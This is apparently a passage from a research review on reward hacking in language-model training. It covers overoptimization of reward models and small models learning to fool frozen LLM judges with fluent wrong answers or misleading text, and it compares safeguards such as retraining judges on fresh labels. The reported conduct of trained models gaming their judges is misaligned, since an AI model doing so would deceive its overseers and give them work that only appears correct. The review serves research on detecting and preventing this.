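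Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used the smaller models' scores for best-of-N selection and to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. As optimization continued, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's score rose and then fell.

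For best-of-N, the large model's score followed the curve

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). The number α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's flaws pull it back down. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimization before quality fell.

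If the reward model's only flaw were normally distributed noise, quality would keep rising with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

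### Small models trained against frozen judges

Wang (2026) studied this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using language models as judges. The task models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Training ran for 150 to 250 steps, and at each step the task model wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems. The judge was given the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. Its preference for "Yes" over "No" became the reward. The judges were not updated during training.

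Wang tested 12 pairings of task model and judge, with two to four runs each, and regularly measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems. The table lists the pairings by the judge's initial AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last column shows the share of the judge's initial TNR lost by steps 101–150. Wang set the cut-off for this measure so that each judge began with a TPR of 0.80.

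| Judge | Task model | Judge's AUC at the start | True accuracy, start and step 150 | Share accepted, start and step 150 | Share of TNR lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.58 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.66, 0.78 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.33, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.91 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.88 | 67% |
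| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.33, 0.21 | 0.59, 0.94 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.69, 0.90 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.33, 0.11 | 0.60, 0.91 | 83% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.33, 0.02 | 0.62, 1.00 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.33, 0.09 | 0.68, 1.00 | 98% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.61, 0.47 | Not recorded | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.61, 0.44 | 0.65, 0.93 | 80% |
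| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.61, 0.43 | 0.78, 0.99 | 97% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points at any stage of training. With the 0.5B model and the Qwen2.5-3B judge, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so judge bias grew from 24 to 66 points.

Judges with a higher initial AUC lost a smaller share of their TNR (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge also lost a smaller share. Size was a poor predictor across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their TNR when paired with the 0.5B model. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers.

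To check whether the judges' scores were the problem, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5B model then improved by 5.4 points on 500 problems, so its failure to improve under the judges came from their scores. The 0.5B model improved by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the training method may have been too weak to teach it much. But a weak training method doesn't explain why the 0.5B model's accuracy collapsed with some judges, because it stayed at about 0.32 with the true answers.

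Accuracy on the training answers was misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 0.23 to 0.47. The models wrote these answers with some randomness. Wang checked four of the pairings where accuracy rose and found that the models had mostly learned to give their most likely answer more consistently. When they always gave that answer, training hardly changed their accuracy on new problems.

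The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary wrong solutions, written fluently, so looking for strange text would not reveal this failure. In one, every step was right except the last sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. An AI agent sorted 220 of these answers by their first error and found a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28.

### Capability gap or judge quality

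Researchers call the exploitation of a flawed reward "reward hacking", and they disagree about what makes it worse. Some blame the capability gap between the task model and the judge. Wang quotes Kenton and colleagues, who write in their 2026 debate-training study that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the model being trained). Others think the judge's own quality matters, whatever model it is scoring.

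Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The task model started slightly below the judge's solve rate of about 67% and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the task model began exploiting it sooner. This result fits the gap view and the other view equally well, because the change both made the judge worse and widened the gap.

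Wang tried to separate the two explanations by comparing pairings chosen in advance. One paired a Qwen2.5-3B judge with a 0.5B model, and the other paired a Qwen2.5-7B judge with a 1.5B model. The first pairing had the larger gap, both in size (6.3 times against 4.9) and in a measure of skill. If the gap determined how long a judge kept its TNR, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, it lost half its TNR 3.5 times sooner and ended up losing twice as much. A second comparison gave the same result on a smaller scale.

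These comparisons are evidence against the gap view, but they don't settle the dispute. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't show that AUC predicted the damage better than the gap did. More importantly, nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they trained. The one exception, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the problems against its task model's 61%, so it was hardly weaker. The judge that Wang compared it with had already lost 97% of its TNR, which left almost no room for a smaller judge to do worse. Nobody has yet run this test with judges clearly weaker than the task model.

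The two views may also overlap. Four of Wang's judges scored both task models, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger one. This agrees with the earlier finding that judges miss more of a stronger model's errors. A wider gap between the judge and the task model could therefore do harm by making the judge less accurate on that model's answers. Either way, the useful measurement before training is how well the judge separates right from wrong answers among the task model's own outputs.

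A model can learn to exploit a judge that is no weaker than itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters judge its own answers to GSM8K and trained it on those verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason and was right about 84% of the time, the judge bias after training was only 8.6 points. The bias cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so there is less room to exploit the judge when the task model is usually right.

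### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., March 2026) tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before scoring. The study used general user requests, which have no answer key, so the researchers treated gpt-oss-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as the ground truth. They trained small Qwen3 models as judges on these scores, then used the judges to train three task models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. gpt-oss-120B then scored the task models' responses.

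Judges that gave a score without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The task models got nearly the highest possible scores from their own judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120B eventually fell. With a larger judge, the gpt-oss-120B scores peaked higher and fell later. Giving the 14B judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120B wrote for each request made it agree more with gpt-oss-120B but did not prevent the failure.

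When the judges were reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores gpt-oss-120B gave the task models also kept rising. But in the best-known case, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that misled the judge about what the task required. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this pattern. Warning the judge about it in its instructions did not help.

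The same outputs also misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small Llama model won about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The other two task models did not do as well. Newer judges may detect these particular outputs, but the problem was not visible on the leaderboard.

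Ordinary tests of the judges didn't predict any of this. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120B slightly better than the 4B reasoning judge did (0.878 against 0.859 on a measure corrected for chance), yet training on their scores had very different results. Models trained on reasoning judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120B's written reasoning exploited them in the usual way, earning high scores only from those judges. The judges that did learn from its reasoning may also have copied its blind spots. If so, whatever fooled them fooled gpt-oss-120B as well, and using it as the reference could not reveal the errors they shared.

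### Safeguards during training

The best-supported safeguard is to keep retraining the judge on fresh labels. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short programs, using four kinds of reward. The first came from a simple reward model, trained once and then frozen. The second and third came from the same reward model, but retrained every 25 steps on 10% of the latest programs, with labels from running the programs' tests in one case and from a judge model in the other. The fourth was the result of running the real tests on every program.

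| Reward | Reward at the end | Actual test score at the end | Highest test score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Retrained on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Real tests | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

Fresh labels prevented most of the collapse, and labels from real tests worked better than labels from a judge. But the experiment had only one run of each kind and used a deliberately crude reward model. The model trained on the real tests also lost a third of its peak score, so some of the decline in the other runs probably came from unstable training rather than the rewards.

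Labelling 10% of the outputs is feasible for a small run. Wang's task models wrote 64 answers per step, so 150 steps would need 960 labels. The grader should keep the labels used to retrain the judge separate from those used to measure its accuracy. The grader should also remeasure the judge's error rates during training, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends whenever the task model changes.

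Using a separate judge for evaluation is a sensible precaution, but it can't replace labels. Zhou had judges from other model families score the answers of the model that had learned to fool itself. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after, while a Gemma judge went from 76% to 92%. A panel that accepted an answer only if all three families agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Errors don't always transfer between judges, though. In Wang's study, answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge. A sharp disagreement between the training judge and the separate one is therefore a good reason to stop training.

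Zhou got a much larger improvement by having the judge commit to its own answer before using the task model's answer. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9%, and the task model didn't learn to fool it when Zhou used this version as the training reward. This works on school mathematics because the judge can solve nearly all the problems. On tasks the judge can't solve, its wrong answers would steer the task model away from correct ones.

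Some other changes didn't help. Gao and colleagues penalized the model for moving too far from the original, but this only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions instead of scoring one, and the task model learned to exploit the judge faster.

The remaining safeguard is to stop training when acceptance rises but accuracy doesn't. This takes fewer labels than tracking accuracy alone. In Wang's example, accuracy fell by 8 points, which is within the margin of error even with 200 labelled answers before training and 200 after. But the gap between acceptance and accuracy grew by 42 points, and 50 labelled answers before and 50 after would have measured that growth to within about 21 points. The answers should come from tasks kept out of training, and the task model should write them with the same settings each time, so that more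 consistent answers aren't mistaken for better ones.

The direction of the judge's errors matters. Reddy M and Karmakar tried an alarm based on the average size of the reward model's errors, regardless of direction, and it did not track the exploitation (rank correlation 0.06). Changes in the judge's own text may give a warning with no extra work. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the task model learned to exploit the judge. Nobody has tested explanation length as an alarm, so a drop in length can prompt a check but can't replace one.

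Without labels, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so Kenton and colleagues prefer a training method whose accuracy stays near its peak to one whose accuracy peaks only briefly. When they trained a critic alongside the task model, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, only 2 points higher than with the judge alone, but it stayed near that level as training continued.
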